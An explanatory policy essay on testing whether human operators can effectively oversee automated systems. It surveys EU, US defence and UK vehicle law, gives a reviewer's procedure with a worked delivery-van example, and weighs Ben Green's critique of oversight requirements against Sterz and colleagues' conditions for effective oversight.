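| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | License a company to oversee vehicles that have nobody in charge on board | Covers the vehicle and the company, not individual operators | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |

The AI Act places duties on *providers*, which develop or sell AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 4 used to require both to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explain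 that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls the new duty an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. An introductory lecture might be enough to comply, although there is little evidence that general AI courses improve supervision.

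Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence means more than attending a course, so a regulator could reasonably ask for proof, but neither article specifies what would count. The provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but the Act does not expressly require a trial with operators.

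The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Earlier research found that pairs made as many automation-bias errors as individuals, so the second check may add little unless the second person actually works alone.

Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as border control and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military systems. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so the two articles do not apply to them directly.

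The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, contains the clearest requirement to show that operators can do their job. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must also verify that the weapon, its displays and the training have been demonstrated to allow operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not specify how many operators should take part in the demonstration or whether it should include a failure. The Arms Control Association, a US non-profit, points out that the Department also leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined.

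One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation by intercepting objects in a sudden or massed attack. A Patriot battery protecting a base from ballistic missiles seems to fit this description, so the duty to demonstrate may not cover it, despite the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and certified operators. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

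By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration urges states to train people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias, but it does not ask states to check whether the training worked.

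Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits what a manufacturer may expect of the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so as to intervene immediately. The user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. The car may signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time and cope safely if she does not respond. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed company is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

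This is a sensible way to deal with the weaknesses of human monitoring, provided the vehicle can cope alone. The licensed company's remote staff still have to catch some problems, and somebody has to check that they can.

### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer may work for a regulator, an insurer or the organisation itself. She can use the same six steps in each case.

1. **The failure.** Write down what the machine does wrong, whether an alarm sounds, what the operator has to do about it, and by when. "Operators monitor the vehicles for safety" is too vague to check.
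2. **Knowledge.** Ask for evidence that the people now on shift can predict this failure. A certificate shows only that they once finished a course.
3. **Detection.** Ask how many operators noticed the failure when somebody staged it without warning. Records of answered alarms are no help if this failure doesn't trigger one.
4. **Time.** Compare the time available with the time that slower operators need. If the average operator is just fast enough, many of the others are too slow.
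5. **Authority.** Find out whether the operator may stop the machine without asking, whether the control works, and what happened to the last person who stopped it needlessly.
6. **Performance under realistic workload.** Ask for results from operators doing the whole job on an ordinary shift, with the usual number of machines and interruptions. The results should include needless interventions.

The reviewer then marks each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. "Unsupported" means that nobody has shown the claim to be true, though it may still be true.

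### An invented case

Suppose each operator in a company's control room supervises eight driverless delivery vans in a town. The reviewer writes down one failure in which a van does not recognise that cones have closed a street, gives no alarm, and drives on at 18 km/h towards people working there. The operator has to press stop early enough for the van to halt before it reaches the cones.

The company's records look good, but nobody has run a failure trial. All 24 operators completed a three-day course and passed its exam. They practised answering the vans' requests for help, one van at a time. In six months of service they answered 11,000 requests, half of them within 9 seconds, and no van hit anybody.

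| Claim | The company's evidence | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know that a van can miss cones | 23 of 24 answered an exam question on this correctly | Supported on the day of the exam; nobody has checked since |
| They notice when it happens | 11,000 answered requests for help | Unsupported, because the vans reported all of those problems themselves |
| They have enough time | Half of requests answered within 9 seconds | Unsupported, because those timings start with an alert |
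| They have the authority to stop a van | A written rule allows it, but managers set a monthly target for fewer stops | Partly supported, because the target discourages operators from using the rule |
| They can do all this with eight vans | None | Unsupported |

The reviewer can check the claim about time with a calculation. The cones appear on the video when the van is 60 metres away, a distance it covers in 12 seconds. The van needs the last 5 metres to stop, and delays in the video and the stop command take up another second, so the operator has about 10 seconds to notice the cones and send the command.

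Suppose she looks at each van's video in turn for 3 seconds, and needs 4 seconds to recognise the problem and press stop. She then has to be looking at the right screen at some point in the first 6 seconds. A full round of eight screens takes 24 seconds, so the chance that she is looking in time is at most (3 + 6) ÷ 24, or about 38%. With four vans, the limit would be 75%. Training can raise these limits only if it changes how she scans the screens or how quickly she responds.

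Six months without a collision does not show that the operators would cope if a van failed to recognise a closed street. That may not have happened in those six months, or workers may have jumped out of the way when it did.

The reviewer should report that the company cannot yet rely on its operators to prevent this accident. Until it runs a failure trial, the company could keep the vans away from roadworks, put safety operators on board, or program the vans to stop at any cone. Even if all 24 operators caught the failure in a trial, the true miss rate could still be about 12%. In Britain, the vans would probably not count as self-driving, because the company relies on somebody watching them to intervene immediately.

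### Green's objection

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if nobody checks whether operators can catch failures. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. The policies assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot. The overseer's presence still reassures officials and the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. In a passage quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), Green writes that such policies "create a loophole" for flawed algorithms and let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm.

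Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly rejects one valid claim in ten. Instead of demanding better software, the agency has a clerk review 200 decisions a day. She has under two and a half minutes for each and cannot see the data the software used, so she signs off on nearly all of them, including the wrong rejections.

Wilson and colleagues add that agencies have a legal incentive to involve a human. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency that adds a clerk may take its decisions outside those protections. Regulators try to prevent this, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, for example, insists that the human input be meaningful.

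Some evidence suggests that blame falls on operators. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She only partly fits Green's description, because an attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The Patriot tactical director, whom the Army's board wanted reprimanded, fits it better because he had only seconds to act.

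The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms is more mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, and the combination usually did better than people working without AI. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of an operator whose job is to prevent a rare disaster.

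Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. This does not follow. If an AI improves from 80% to 90% accuracy and the combination improves from 82% to 87%, the combination is now less accurate than the AI alone because of the person, but outcomes are still better than before.

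### The reply

People can oversee machines effectively under the right conditions, and Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four. In their account, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has all of them:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does in ways that matter.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of stepping in.
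- *Self-control*: she can direct her own actions and keep her attention on the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

The knowledge or power a human overseer needs depends on the risk, so oversight that is good enough for one job may be too weak for another.

The benefits clerk does not know enough to oversee the system. The Uber operator was trained and able to brake, but was watching a television show. At the delivery company, a written rule lets operators press stop, but the monthly target makes them less willing to do so. A reviewer who asks only about knowledge, time and authority could miss this, so she should also ask what would tempt a capable operator not to act.

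Employers can influence all four conditions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can reduce an overseer's motivation and attention, and that threats from another person can take away her self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy, although it accepts that designers cannot stop an overseer who intends to do the job badly.

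Sterz and colleagues' account is a definition, so no experiment could refute it. Whenever oversight fails, a defender can say one of the conditions must have been missing. The conditions are useful in a dispute with Green only if they are assessed before anyone knows whether the operator caught the failure.

Green could also accept the whole account and reply that agencies rarely meet the conditions and that policies rarely make them check whether they do. His own proposal is close to this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they adopt the algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about how often real workplaces can meet the conditions, and whether a legal requirement for oversight encourages agencies to try to meet them or only to pretend that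 they have.

An experiment could measure how often oversight works. Independent assessors would rate how well each of, say, 40 workplaces met the four conditions, and other people would then stage the same kind of failure at each. If operators caught 95% of failures at the workplaces that met the conditions and 50% elsewhere, the conditions would be a useful standard for regulators. If operators caught only 60% even at the best-rated workplaces, Green's pessimism would be justified, at least for that kind of work.

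Researchers could test whether oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable by giving officials the same description of an algorithm and its error rate. Half the officials, chosen at random, would also read that an employee reviews each decision, with no evidence that the reviews catch errors. If these officials approved the algorithm much more often, the mention of a reviewer alone would be making it look acceptable. Accident records could help show whether people are blamed for harm they couldn't have prevented, if investigators noted whether each person punished had the time, information and authority to prevent it.

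The crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiment support Green's complaint about untested oversight, but failure training helped Bahner and colleagues' students, so poor oversight can sometimes be fixed. The fairest rule would be to give an organisation no credit for human oversight until it has tested that oversight. This would close the loophole that worries Green while still allowing arrangements that work.

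### When to check again

A good trial result describes certain people using one version of a system under certain conditions. Five events should prompt a new check.

| Event | What may have changed | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Where the system fails, and how the failure looks | Run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and compare their errors |
| New group of operators | Knowledge, habits and speed | Give a sample of the newcomers the original failure trial |
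| New conditions of use | The signs of failure and the time available | Repeat the timing calculation, then stage the failure in those conditions |
| Long period without intervention | Whether operators still notice failures, and can still take over | Stage a failure in a simulator without saying what the session is for |
| Near miss | Whichever claim turned out to be false | Present the same event to other operators |

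A company that updates its software every week cannot run a full trial each time, but it can compare the new version's errors with the old version's. If the new version makes only errors that the old version also made, and those errors look the same to operators and leave them as much time to respond, the old trial's result is probably still a fair guide. If some of the errors are new, the company should test operators on them before it releases the update.

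A long period without interventions may mean that a system has improved or that its operators have stopped catching its failures, and the log alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a system has needed an intervention about once every 500 hours, and its operators have caught nearly every failure. In 3,000 hours they should intervene about six times, and if nothing has changed, the chance that they never intervene is only about 1 in 400. The organisation should decide in advance how long a period without interventions will prompt a check, because nobody is likely to ask for one while everything seems fine.

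The legal requirements for new testing or review mostly concern changes to the machine. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires more testing when a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, and a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. The armed services must also review training periodically, but the arrival of less experienced crews does not by itself require a new demonstration.

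Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A planned update therefore doesn't count, even if it changes where the system makes errors. Public bodies and some other deployers will have to describe their oversight arrangements before they first use certain high-risk systems, and update the description when it is out of date. If all their staff changed, they could update the description without testing the new staff. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

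Managers should establish why a near miss happened before they retrain the person involved and close the case. Suppose a delivery van stops a metre from a road worker only because he shouted and the operator happened to hear him. The company should first find out whether she failed to see the cones, saw them too late, or hesitated because of the monthly target. It should then show a recording of the incident to several of her colleagues without telling them what to look for. If most of them also miss the cones, retraining her will not be enough to protect road workers.
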